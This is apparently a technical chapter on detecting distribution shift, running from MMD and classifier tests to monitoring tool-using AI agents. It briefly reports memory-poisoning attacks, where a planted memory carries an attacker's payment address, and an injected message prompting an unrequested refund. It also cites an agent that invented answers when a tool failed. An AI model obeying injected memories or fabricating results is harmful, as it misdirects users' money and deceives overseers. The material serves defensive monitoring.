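For the refund requests, "yes" is 1, "no" is 0 and σ is 1. Two requests have a similarity of 1 if they match on both features, 0.607 if they differ on one and 0.368 if they differ on both. The average similarity is 0.645 within P, 0.684 within Q and 0.645 between them. The squared MMD is 0.645 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.645, or 0.039, so it detects a change that both single-feature scores miss.

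With samples, the operator averages over pairs of items. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard unbiased estimate, which leaves out each item's similarity to itself, because that is always 1 and would inflate the within-sample averages. This estimate can be negative. If each window contains only two values, 0 and 2, the within-sample similarity is 0.135 in both and the average between them is 0.568, so the estimate is 0.135 + 0.135 − 1.135, or −0.865. Keeping the self-comparisons gives 0 here, but that version is too high on average when nothing has changed. A negative value means the samples show no sign of a difference.

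MMD belongs to the same family as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and Wasserstein-1, but its test functions are smooth and of limited size. Gretton and colleagues use the term "witness function" for the test function whose average differs most between P and Q. Up to scale, its value at an item is the item's average similarity to P minus its average similarity to Q. For the refund requests, it is −0.039 at the two combinations that became more common and +0.039 at the two that vanished, so an operator can use it to find the requests most typical of the new month.

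The kernel determines whether MMD can detect every change. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) restates the condition: MMD is a metric if the kernel is "characteristic", which means that no two different distributions have the same average similarity to every possible item. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but a polynomial kernel of degree two is not, and Gretton and colleagues point out that it cannot separate two distributions with the same mean and variance.

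### Bandwidth and saturation

A characteristic kernel guarantees only that the true MMD is above 0 when the distributions differ. How far above depends heavily on the bandwidth. In the simplest case, every historical item lies at one point and every current item lies at another, a distance d away. Both within-sample similarities are then 1, and

MMD² = 2(1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

| Distance d | MMD² with σ = 1 | MMD² with σ = 10 |
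|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the first row, the same change scores 79 times as high under the narrower bandwidth. The first column shows saturation, as moves of 5 and 50 units both score about 2, the maximum, because the old and new items have almost no similarity in either case. Wasserstein-1 would give 5 and 50. An MMD near its maximum therefore can't reliably show an operator whether a shift is still growing.

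For data that are more spread out, very small and very large bandwidths both fail. Gretton and colleagues explain that at a bandwidth of zero each item is similar only to itself, at a very large one all items look alike, and the measured MMD goes to 0 in both cases. They use the median distance between items in the pooled sample as a compromise, and call it a heuristic. This "median heuristic" is still a common default. But if the operator recomputes it every month, the scale changes with the data and the monthly scores are no longer comparable. Computing the bandwidth once, from the reference sample, avoids this.

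Computing time is a further constraint, because comparing 10,000 historical requests with 1,000 current ones involves about 60 million distinct pairs. Gretton and colleagues also give a version whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of requests, but it needs much more data to detect the same change.

### Loss of power in many dimensions

MMD can become less sensitive to shift on text embeddings, which often have hundreds of dimensions. If the refund example had 18 more yes/no features that were evenly split, independent of everything else and unchanged, the total variation over all 20 features would still be 0.5. With σ = 1, however, the squared MMD would fall from 0.039 to 0.00075, about a fiftieth of its original value, because chance differences on the irrelevant features make pairs of requests less similar.

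Kernel tests can lose power (the chance of detecting a real shift) as the dimension of the data rises. Researchers once commonly believed otherwise, and Gretton and colleagues had reported good results for simulated data with up to 2,500 dimensions. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) trace the belief partly to the choice of simulated shifts. If the mean moves in every coordinate, each added dimension brings more evidence of a change, so the test seems to keep its power. They argue that a fair comparison keeps the KL divergence constant as dimensions are added, for instance by moving the mean in one coordinate only. When they compared tests this way, power fell as the dimension rose at every bandwidth they tried.

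Their approximation shows the size of the effect. Let P and Q be Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance 1, and let the mean move by one standard deviation in one coordinate. The KL divergence is then 0.5 in any number of dimensions D, but with the median heuristic

MMD² ≈ 1 / (e(D + 2))

which is about 0.03 for 10 dimensions and 0.0005 for 768. The error of the estimate does not grow with the dimension, and this is another reason for the mistaken belief. What shrinks is the quantity itself, until sampling noise hides it. The median heuristic was the best choice in this example, but it did badly with heavier-tailed Laplace data and a Laplace kernel, where a much larger bandwidth preserved more of the signal.

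The MMD test can still detect differences in high-dimensional data. Gretton and colleagues compared gene-expression measurements from healthy and tumour tissue, with 12,600 dimensions and a sample size of only 25, and the test missed the difference in about 1% of repetitions. A disease that alters many genes at once is more like the easy simulations than the fair ones. A new topic in customers' requests may likewise change many coordinates of an embedding, while a subtle change of wording may change few. The coordinates of text embeddings are also correlated, so the test may lose less power than one would expect from their number.

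Changes in correlation are particularly easy to miss. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, study the energy distance, which uses ordinary distances instead of similarities and is equivalent to an MMD with a suitable kernel. They show that in high dimensions it detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. A shift like the one in the refund table changes neither. They propose dividing the coordinates into groups and building the distance between items from the distances within each group, which restores sensitivity to changes inside a group. The operator then has to put features whose correlation matters in the same group, such as the refund amount and the customer's verification status.

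### The classifier two-sample test

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. If it succeeds on cases it has not seen, the two samples differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2017), in *Revisiting classifier two-sample tests*, set out five steps:

1. Label every historical item 0 and every current item 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the items and split them into a training set and a test set.
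3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set, which is the score.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

Equal numbers of historical and new items matter because, with 10,000 historical items and 1,000 new ones, a classifier that calls everything historical would be right 91% of the time. With equal numbers, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n test items. For 200 items the standard deviation is 0.035, so guessing would score above 0.558 about one time in 20.

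The score has a direct link to total variation. Tao and colleagues start from the fact that the lowest error any classifier can achieve on balanced data is ½ − ½TV. Rearranged, this gives

TV = 2 × (best possible accuracy) − 1

In the original example of the four actions, total variation is 0.10, so no classifier can have an accuracy above 0.55. The best one labels deletions as new and look-ups as old, and guesses on the rest. For the two refund features, total variation is 0.5 and the best accuracy is 0.75, which a classifier achieves by labeling a request as new whenever the two answers match.

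A trained classifier may do worse than the best possible one, so its true accuracy gives only a lower bound on total variation. A logistic regression that uses the two refund features separately would have an accuracy of 0.5 and give a lower bound of 0, because neither feature alone carries information about the month. Adding the product of the two features would raise the accuracy to 0.75. An accuracy near 0.5 can therefore mean either that nothing has changed or that the classifier cannot represent the change.

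Sampling error can also push the measured accuracy above the true one. An accuracy of 0.58 on 1,000 test items suggests a total variation of at least 0.16, but a rough 95% allowance for chance lowers that bound to about 0.11. Michel and Näf (2020) develop bounds of this kind with formal guarantees in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*. They do so because two real samples almost never come from exactly the same distribution, so learning only that they differ is not very informative. They interpret the bound as the smallest fraction of cases that point to a difference.

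Some papers report the same information as the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2 × error), which is twice the classifier's lower bound on total variation and runs from 0 to 2. It is 0.2 for the best classifier of the four actions and 1.0 for the best classifier of the refund features. *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) objects that nobody can say which values count as "similar", a weakness it says many other distance measures share. Total variation is somewhat easier to interpret because it is a share of cases.

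The test needs a lot of data because items used to train the classifier can't be used for testing. Under the approximation by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.55 would detect the shift in the four actions about 41% of the time with 200 test items and 94% of the time with 1,000, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A flexible classifier may be more accurate, but it needs more training data, which leaves less for the test. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) analyzes a simple case in which only the mean of a Gaussian shifts. In that case, a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy is as good as the best possible test up to a constant factor. When the shift is small and the dimension high, the paper's formulas imply that the classifier test needs about 2.5 times as much data.

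A classifier can learn which aspects of the data matter, whereas a kernel test needs a representation fixed in advance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared the two approaches on distinguishing categories of papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Over five pairs of categories, a small neural network detected the difference in every trial, to the precision they report. The full MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, and a version that needs less computation did so in 24% to 97%. The test sets held between 138 and 394 papers. These results are encouraging for text, but the difference between research topics is large, so they are weak evidence about detecting small changes in how customers phrase a request.

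The classifier's output for individual items is also useful. For a deletion, the best classifier gives a probability of 0.15/(0.05 + 0.15), or 0.75, that the item is new. Dividing this by the remaining 0.25 gives the density ratio of 3, which operators can use to reweight old data. Items with the highest probabilities show what has changed, but sometimes the change is trivial. If the data include order numbers that rise over time, the classifier can separate the months almost perfectly from those alone. The distributions do differ in that case, but the operator learns nothing about the agent. Operators should therefore remove dates, software versions and running numbers from the data before training.

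### Averages and Gaussian summaries

The embedding score that takes the least computation is the distance between the average embeddings of the two windows. It requires storing only one list of numbers per window and is the same as an MMD with the kernel x · y, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It detects an overall shift in one direction but misses any change that leaves the average the same. For example, suppose one coordinate measures a customer's tone, from −1 for very friendly to +1 for very angry. If half of past requests were at −1 and half at +1, and all current ones are at 0, the average is 0 in both windows. The score is therefore 0, while the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1 is 0.35.

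A Gaussian summary keeps the covariances as well, which record how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. The usual score is then the Fréchet distance, the Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances. For a single coordinate with means μ and standard deviations s, its square is

(μ_P − μ_Q)² + (s_P − s_Q)²

This detects the change in tone, because the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0, which gives a score of 1. It also detects the correlation between the two refund features, but it cannot detect the three-feature shift, which leaves every mean and covariance unchanged.

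The Fréchet distance also cannot separate two different distributions that have the same mean and variance. Suppose half of the items in P are at −1 and half at +1, while in Q one eighth are at −2, three quarters at 0 and one eighth at +2. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the Fréchet distance is 0. They share no values, so total variation is 1, and the squared MMD with σ = 1 is 0.15. Gretton and colleagues illustrate MMD with a less extreme pair, a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with equal means and variances. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and the witness function shows the difference in both regions.

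Tao and colleagues report that researchers widely assume embeddings of images and text to be Gaussian. If that is true, the mean and covariance describe the distribution completely. Customer requests, however, tend to form clusters by topic, and a mixture of clusters can change considerably without altering its mean or covariance. The covariance is also hard to estimate from little data. For embeddings with 768 dimensions it has 295,296 distinct entries, and a window of a few hundred requests cannot estimate them well.

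### What the embedding makes visible

All of these scores are computed from a representation of the text, so they can only detect changes that alter that representation. If customers stop asking about parcels and start asking about data protection, the embeddings will probably change a lot. But an embedding may hardly change when "do not delete the record" becomes "delete the record", or when one digit of an account number changes, because the topic and most of the words stay the same.

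Suppose that a change of topic moves an embedding by 1 unit and a dropped "not" moves it by 0.05. If every request in the window changed in the same way, the formula for two points with σ = 1 would give a squared MMD of 0.79 for the new topic and 0.0025 for the missing "not", even though the missing "not" could reverse what the agent does in every case. A narrower bandwidth would raise the score for the missing "not", but it would also make ordinary variation in wording look large. If two texts have identical embeddings, no measure computed from the embeddings can separate them, just as no f-divergence could detect a shift between two actions that the shop had merged into one category.

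Experiments with images confirm that the representation can matter as much as the test. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on two sets of features from the same trained image classifier. The first set was the classifier's confidence in each class. The second measured how far the signals inside one of its layers lay from their average for each class. Both sets had one number per class, and each number was given its own Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. On several standard image collections, tests on the internal signals detected covariate shifts more often, in many cases by a wide margin. The researchers expected no great improvement for label shift, because the confidences already contain the network's information about the classes, and they found none.

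*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) gives evidence that richer features are not always better. It compares a new method with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and MMD, each applied to a classifier's confidences and to its embeddings. The new method uses only the classifier's confidence in its answer for each image, and checks whether the share of images above certain confidence levels has left its expected range. Overall, it detected shifts in ImageNet, a large image collection, better than the alternatives, although part of the gain may come from the different test. A single well-chosen number can evidently work better than a long embedding when the shift affects the classifier's confidence. Such a method would miss a shift that leaves confidence unchanged, such as when a customer-service agent confidently follows an instruction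 with a missing "not".

The shop should keep exact fields as separate features next to the embedding, such as amounts, account numbers, the presence of words like "not" and the action requested. A classifier can use them together with the embedding. The shop can also test a representation before relying on it by introducing a known shift. It could take 1,000 past requests, remove every "not", and check whether the score between the edited and unedited requests is higher than the score between two unedited samples. Whenever it changes the embedding model, it should re-embed the reference sample and repeat the check. Coordinates from different models are not comparable, so comparing new embeddings with old ones would produce a large score even if customers had sent the same requests.

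## What can be scored in an AI agent

An agent leaves several kinds of records. For the shop's agent, these are the request, any stored document it reads, its tool calls, their results and its reply. Any of these can shift while the others stay the same, and they contain different kinds of data, so they need different measures.

### Channels and suitable measures

| Channel | Suitable measures |
|---|---|
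| User requests | MMD or a classifier on embeddings, with amounts and account details as separate features |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | An f-divergence on the shares of sources and error codes; MMD or a classifier for the text |
| Choice of tool | An f-divergence on the share of each tool |
| Order of tool calls | An f-divergence on pairs of consecutive calls, or edit distance |
| Arguments of tool calls | Wasserstein-1 for amounts and an f-divergence for categories, separately for each tool |
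| Final answers | MMD or a classifier on embeddings, with exact fields such as promised dates as separate features |
| Refusals | The change in the refusal rate for each type of request |
| Length | Kolmogorov-Smirnov or Wasserstein-1 on the number of steps and words |

The order of an agent's tool calls can change while each tool's share of the calls stays the same. Suppose the agent used to verify a customer's identity before every deletion, and now deletes first in half of these cases. "Verify, then delete" falls from 100% to 50% of the pairs containing these two calls, a total variation of 0.5. Counting pairs can still miss changes in longer patterns, and 30 tools give 900 possible pairs. Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another, uses the whole order. But it compares only two runs at a time, so the operator has to average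 it over many pairs of runs.

Tool arguments need a separate score for each tool, because "amount" may mean a refund in one tool and a stock level in another. Order numbers are new in almost every run, so a divergence on the numbers themselves would be high even if nothing had changed. The operator can instead record a property of the order, such as whether it belongs to the customer who wrote.

A rise in refusals may mean the agent has become more cautious, or that customers are asking for more things it should refuse. Measuring the refusal rate separately for each type of request helps to tell these apart, unless the agent's behaviour and the customers' requests both change within a type at the same time.

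### The probability of a trajectory

The same difficulty affects every channel, because the agent and its environment jointly produce a trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions in one run. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), which gives the probability of each action aₜ given the history hₜ, meaning the request and all earlier actions and observations.

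Let ω(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ) be the probability that the environment returns observation oₜ after that history and action. The environment includes tools, databases and customers, so the opening request is its first observation, o₀. If stopping counts as an action, the probability of a trajectory τ under the reference distribution is

P(τ) = ω_P(o₀) × Π π_P(aₜ | hₜ) × Π ω_P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

where Π means a product over all steps. The current distribution Q has the same form, with π_Q and ω_Q. Dividing Q(τ) by P(τ) and taking the logarithm turns the products into sums:

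ln[Q(τ)/P(τ)] = ln[ω_Q(o₀)/ω_P(o₀)] + Σ ln[π_Q(aₜ | hₜ)/π_P(aₜ | hₜ)] + Σ ln[ω_Q(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)/ω_P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)]

The KL divergence is the average of this expression over current runs. For a given history, the average of ln(π_Q/π_P) over the current agent's actions is itself a KL divergence, between the new and old policies at that point. The same holds for the environment's responses. Writing E_Q for an average over current runs, and counting the request as step 0 of the environment, the result is

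KL(Q‖P) = Σ E_Q[KL(π_Q‖π_P)] + Σ E_Q[KL(ω_Q‖ω_P)]

The left-hand sum contains the agent terms, and the right-hand sum contains the environment terms. The equation is exact even if the steps are not independent.

Suppose the agent looks up an order, the order system returns "found" or "not found", and the agent then either issues a refund or answers. The table shows two different changes that double or nearly double the refund rate.

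| | Historical | Order system changes | Agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not found" results | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Refunds after "found" | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Refunds after "not found" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Refunds overall | 9.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Environment terms | 0 | 0.154 | 0 |
| Agent terms | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |

A score computed from refunds alone is the same in both cases, a total variation of 0.09. The trajectory terms differ, and they indicate whether the shop needs to fix the order system or the agent.

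The terms also show where an indirect change started. If the agent starts looking up orders by name instead of by number, it may get more "not found" results, which will raise a score on tool results. But the environment terms stay at zero as long as the order system responds to each kind of search as it did before.

### Logs and replay

In the example, the shop could separate the two causes by counting refunds after each result in its logs. But real histories are long texts that rarely repeat, so the operator usually has no past runs with the same history to compare. The operator can group similar histories, but a change within a group may look like a change in the agent. For instance, if the orders the system finds now have more serious problems, refunds after "found" will rise even though the agent would treat each case as before.

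Logs also don't record what the old agent would have done in situations it never met. When a new error message appears, the operator can see how the current agent responds, but π_P for that history is unknown. Incomplete logs, such as those that omit the instructions or tool descriptions the agent received, make this worse.

Replaying fixed inputs avoids much of this problem. The operator saves a set of histories, each ending just before an action, and runs both versions of the agent on each history several times. Because the inputs are identical, any difference in the actions beyond random variation comes from the agents. The operator records the next action without carrying it out, so the test issues no refunds.

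The result depends on which saved histories the operator uses. Past histories show how differently the new agent would act in past situations, while the agent terms in the equation average over current histories. To estimate that average, the operator has to run the old agent on current histories, which requires access to the old version. To test the environment, the operator can resend saved tool calls and compare the results. Calls that change data should go to a test copy of the system.

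### Accumulation within a run

Small changes per step can become large changes per run. Suppose an agent begins to take a new action with a probability of 1% at each step, whatever happened before. The chance that a 50-step run contains the action at least once is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395

or 39.5%. The chance is 9.6% for 10 steps and 86.6% for 200. If the other actions keep their relative frequencies and the environment stays the same, the total variation is 0.01 for single actions but 0.395 for whole 50-step runs.

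The calculation depends on how the new action is spread across runs. If runs are equally long and the agent takes the action at every step of one run in a hundred, it still makes up 1% of steps, but only 1% of runs contain it. An operator should therefore measure both shares. The KL terms add up over steps, and a longer run can have a larger divergence even if the change per step is the same, so comparisons between tasks of different lengths need an average per step.

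Later inputs also depend on earlier outputs, because each action and its result become part of the history. Lv and colleagues call this effect a cascading shift. A misread request can lead to the wrong tool call, whose result misleads the agent at the next step. *Agent Drift* suggests a similar mechanism for style, in which one unnecessarily long reply becomes a precedent for later ones. An agent's inputs can therefore shift even when nothing outside the agent has changed.

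### Shifts in queries, actions, observations and domains

Lv and colleagues divide the shifts that tool-using agents face into four kinds. A query shift changes what users ask or how they phrase it. An action shift changes the tools available to the agent, including their names, rules or dependencies, but not the agent's policy. An observation shift changes what the tools return. A domain shift changes all three together while the underlying problem keeps its structure. All four kinds start in the environment in the trajectory equation, where tool descriptions are part of the history.

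The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, after training it in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate correct runs, while reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. The training set had 6,050 tasks and the test set had 880. The tasks in both sets involved using 12 tools to look up places in Beijing, calculate distances and find ticket prices. The table gives each version's accuracy at the end of training; the unchanged baselines can be calculated from the reported accuracies and ratios.

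| Shift | Change in the test | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same conditions as in training | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Query | Irrelevant text surrounds the request | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Action | A random identifier replaces the distance tool's name | 60.2% | 87.8% |
| Action | The tools' dependencies run in reverse | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Observation | Results arrive in a less structured format | 82.2% | 90.5% |
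| Observation | The adult-price tool returns nothing, but a substitute exists | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Observation | The adult-price tool names its substitute in an error message | 48.9% | 88.5% |
| Domain | Medical registration replaces map queries | 59.2% | 87.8% |

The reinforcement-learning version was more accurate than the supervised version in every test except the one with irrelevant text, but it also started from a higher baseline. Measured from each version's own baseline, the reinforcement-learning version lost much less accuracy with the renamed tool, the substitute named in an error message and the new domain. It lost more in the other four tests, though only slightly more with the less structured format. With irrelevant text, its accuracy fell by 30 percentage points, against 7 for the supervised version. The amount of visible change was also a poor guide to the loss. The new domain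 changed the requests, tools and results, yet the reinforcement-learning version lost less than four points there, while it lost more than 40 when one tool returned an empty result.

A small edit to a tool's description can matter too. When the researchers changed the adult ticket discount factor from 0.5 to 0.1, the supervised version's accuracy fell to 68.9%, and in one case it identified the new rule but still gave the answer from the old one. An embedding of the description might barely change after such an edit, so operators should store tool descriptions word for word and record every edit.

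The experiments also show that an operator who monitors refusal rates can miss a large rise in impossible tasks. When a necessary tool failed and there was no substitute, the supervised model refused in only about 0.2% of cases and usually invented an answer.

These losses come from a small model and a narrow set of tasks. The researchers replaced the distance tool with a real mapping service, retrained both versions and found similar patterns, so the simulated tools are less likely to have caused the losses. The exact size of the losses is less certain. With reversed dependencies, the supervised version's accuracy jumped from 15.1% to 39.7% between its last two checkpoints, and the paper's summary table gives a smaller loss than its detailed results.

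The losses also depend on the training data. The researchers retrained the supervised version on a mixture in which about 30% of the runs contained deliberate disturbances. This reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 50.4% to 4.1% on a test where a familiar tool's new description forbade its old use.

### The Agent Stability Index

Research on how agents change over time is still sparse. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems, and found 105 on behavioural evaluation but only 14 on whether a system's validity lasts. *Agent Drift* introduced the Agent Stability Index in January 2026 as one attempt to measure such change. It combines twelve components, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability.

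| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of calls; distribution of arguments |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement; messages needed for a handoff; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in answer length; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

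The index averages the three components in each group, multiplies each average by its weight and adds the results. It uses rolling windows of 50 interactions and signals drift when the total stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

A weighted sum can hide a severe change in one part. If the rate of human intervention reached its worst possible score and everything else stayed perfect, the index would fall only to 0.933. If all three tool-use components fell to zero instead, the index would be 0.75, which is still not below the threshold. For a shop with a single agent, the coordination group doesn't apply, and setting it to 1 would keep a quarter of the index at its maximum.

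The scaling of the components matters as much as their weights. KL divergence has no upper limit, and a chi-squared test statistic grows with the amount of data for a given change in shares, but *Agent Drift* gives no formula for converting either to the 0–1 scale. The length component uses the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it would miss a change that made every answer twice as long, because the ratio would be the same in windows before and after the change.

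The published results come from 847 simulated workflows. The paper's limitations section refers to data from enterprise applications in financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months, but its methods section describes the workflows, their time spans and their correctness labels as simulated. Systems with an index below 0.70 completed 50.6% of tasks and needed 0.98 human interventions per task, while those above 0.85 completed 87.3% and needed 0.31. The intervention comparison is partly circular because human intervention is one of the index's components. Since the results follow from the simulation's assumptions, they cannot establish how often real agents drift or how much drift harms their performance.

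An operator could still use the twelve components as a checklist. Reporting them separately would show which part of the agent's behaviour had changed, and the operator would not have to decide how many changed tool calls equal one human intervention.

### Scoring a memory by intervention

Some scores measure the effect of one input rather than the distance between two periods. Many agents store earlier solutions and user preferences, and retrieve a few of these memories before each action. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it "memory drift" when a misleading or malicious memory diverts the agent.

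They illustrate this with an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while an ordinary-looking one contains an attacker's payment address. Scores based on the text favour the wrong memory. The researchers instead measure a memory's effect in four steps:

1. Restore the agent's state just before an action and let the run continue.
2. Restore the same state, rewrite one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping its useful facts, and run the agent again.
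3. Record whether the action changed, an attack disappeared, a rule violation disappeared, or a failed task succeeded.
4. Repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result for each of these four questions.

The memory drift score is the resulting list of four yes-or-no answers. It does not weight the answers, so a prevented attack remains visible even if the other three are "no". It also supports a causal conclusion that a divergence cannot support, if the two runs match in every other respect and the rewriting removes only the harmful part.

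Testing one memory at a time can miss the cause of an attack when two memories contain the same malicious address and either is enough to mislead the agent. Rewriting one leaves the attack in place, so neither appears responsible. Testing each memory by replay is also too slow during live use, so Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model on the replay results to predict the four answers before the agent acts. They used the highest predicted probability as the memory's risk.

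With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the model found 55% to 73% of the drift-inducing memories on three benchmarks, at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The best of several general-purpose language models found 40% to 56%. Drift-inducing memories were rare, making up about 4% of the total on the hardest benchmark, so this setting would give about 23 correct flags and 96 wrong ones per 1,000 memories there.

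These benchmarks contain deliberately poisoned memories, so they provide little evidence about ordinary memories that slowly go out of date. The method could still complement a shift score. If refunds rose after the shop added new documents to the agent's memory, a divergence would measure the change, and intervention could help find the document that caused it.

### Variation between identical runs

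Replay comparisons need a baseline because the same agent can respond differently to identical inputs. Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts 20 or 30 times on two models in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*. Temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, was 0 in some tests and 0.7 in others. At 0, a model should in principle always choose its most probable next word.

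The study divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0, this fraction was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, which ran on a provider's servers, and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, which ran locally. Small changes in the prompt raised the fractions to 0.57 and 0.27. At temperature 0.7, both were about 0.99 even for identical prompts, so nearly every run gave a different answer.

A fraction of 0.24 means about seven distinct answers in 30 runs, not that a quarter of answers differ from the rest. If 24 runs gave the same answer and the other six each gave a different one, two runs chosen at random would differ 37% of the time. If all seven answers were about equally common, they would differ almost 90% of the time. The lowest possible fraction with 30 runs is 0.033, which occurs when every answer is identical.

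The study measures differences in wording, so a harmless paraphrase counts as variation, and changing one important digit hardly affects the overlap between answers. It tested only single replies, and its data were not yet public when it appeared. Even so, it gives a reason to run every saved input several times. The operator should compare the difference between the old and new agents with the difference between two batches from the old agent.

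An agent's decisions can vary randomly between runs without a distribution shift. If the agent issues a refund in 30% of repeated runs on the same borderline case, that 30% is part of the reference distribution. A shift occurs when the probability changes to, say, 45%, and comparing one run before the change with one run after it can't reveal that.

### Silent model updates

A shop that rents its agent's model from a provider may not know when the model changes. The provider might replace the model, alter its hidden instructions or change the software that runs it, without changing the interface. Using a dated version of the model helps but does not rule out every change. Nicholson used a dated version of gpt-4o-mini but could not see how the provider grouped requests or sampled words.

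The operator can test for such changes by sending a fixed set of prompts directly to the model, without tools or memory. The reference answers should include several samples for each prompt, collected while the agent was working acceptably. The operator then resends the prompts at regular intervals with the same settings and compares the new answers with the stored ones.

Temperature affects what the test can detect. Suppose a model must answer "refund" or "decline" in one word, and the probability of "refund" rises from 0.30 to 0.45. At temperature 0, the model gives its most probable answer, which is "decline" both times, so the test would usually miss the change. At temperature 1, the frequencies of the two answers reveal the change, but only with enough samples. With 20 answers before and 20 after, the expected difference of 0.15 is about as large as its standard error, which is weak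 evidence. With 50 such prompts, the average difference would be about seven standard errors if all the probabilities rose by the same amount. If some rose and others fell, the changes could cancel out in the average, so the operator should also compute a distance for each prompt.

A gradual rollout is harder to detect. If the provider sends 10% of requests to a new model whose answers are at a total variation distance of 0.30 from the old model's, the resulting mixture is at a distance of only 0.03 from the old answers. The test also covers only the chosen prompts, so an unchanged result on refund questions gives little assurance about deletions.

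When a model's weights are public, the operator can run a local copy as the reference and compare its answers with those from the provider's service. The provider's software or numerical precision can change the answers even if the weights are identical, so the test shows only whether the answers match, not whether the model is the same. If the answers have changed, the failure rates in the operator's risk model may no longer apply, even if the model's name is the same.

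### Runs that leave their task

Some researchers use "drift" for a single run that departs from its assigned task. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) say a run drifts at the first step at which it no longer follows any valid sequence of steps for completing the task. Reading the refund policy before or after looking up an order may be equally valid, so making these calls in a different sequence is not necessarily drift by this definition.

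Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to correct an address, and a malicious message in the customer's file causes the agent to issue a refund. El Hamraoui and colleagues distinguish this from a case where the agent only reads the wrong information. After a temporary mistake that changed no data, restarting from an earlier step may be enough. If the malicious message is still there, the agent also needs a warning, or it may make the same mistake again. Restarting does not undo a refund, and their system refers any run that has changed external data to a human.

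This kind of drift can occur without a distribution shift. If 2% of runs left their task last year and 2% leave it in the same ways this month, the shift score may be zero even though those runs still cause harm. The distribution can also shift without this drift, as when the newspaper story about data brokers tripled the share of deletions but caused no run to leave its task.

In *Nautilus Compass*, Wang (2026) uses "persona drift" to describe coding agents that forget a user's instructions or repeat mistakes during long sessions. The system compares each user prompt with handwritten descriptions of good and bad behaviour. Its score is the prompt's average similarity to the three best-matching good descriptions minus its average similarity to the three best-matching bad ones. The score therefore uses no historical distribution as a reference, and it measures the user's prompt instead of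 the agent's response. Rewriting abstract rules as concrete first-person sentences raised the chance of ranking an aligned prompt above a deviating one from 51%, barely better than guessing, to 79%.

An operator can connect single-run drift to a shift score by labelling a random sample of runs each month as on or off task. If 4 of 200 runs were off task in the reference sample and 12 of 200 were this month, the shares would be 0.02 and 0.06, and the total variation would be 0.04. Labelling runs takes more work than counting tool calls, but it can detect a rise in off-task runs that use the same tools in the same proportions as before.

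## How large a score must be to count as a shift

A rise from 4 to 12 off-task runs in samples of 200 may be a real change or chance. If the true rate were 4% in both months, the two counts would still differ by eight or more about one time in twenty. Every shift score has this problem, because two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly.

### Scores when nothing has changed

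The PSI, total variation and the other divergences are never negative, so when nothing has changed, chance differences between two samples can only raise them above zero. But the unbiased MMD estimate averages zero in that case.

For the PSI, the size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose a category has the same true share p in both periods, and the operator estimates it from n current and m reference items. The difference between the two estimates averages zero and has variance p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m). For small differences, the PSI is roughly the sum of the squared differences, each divided by p, so each category contributes about (1 − p)(1/n + 1/m). Over B categories, the terms 1 − p add up to B − 1, which gives

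average PSI with no shift ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

When the distribution has not shifted, the PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, whose percentiles are in any statistics package. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) gives this result for a fixed reference, where 1/m drops out, and the matching cut-off for two samples of equal size. For ten categories the 95th percentile is 16.9, so the PSI of an unshifted distribution exceeds 16.9(1/n + 1/m) about one time in twenty.

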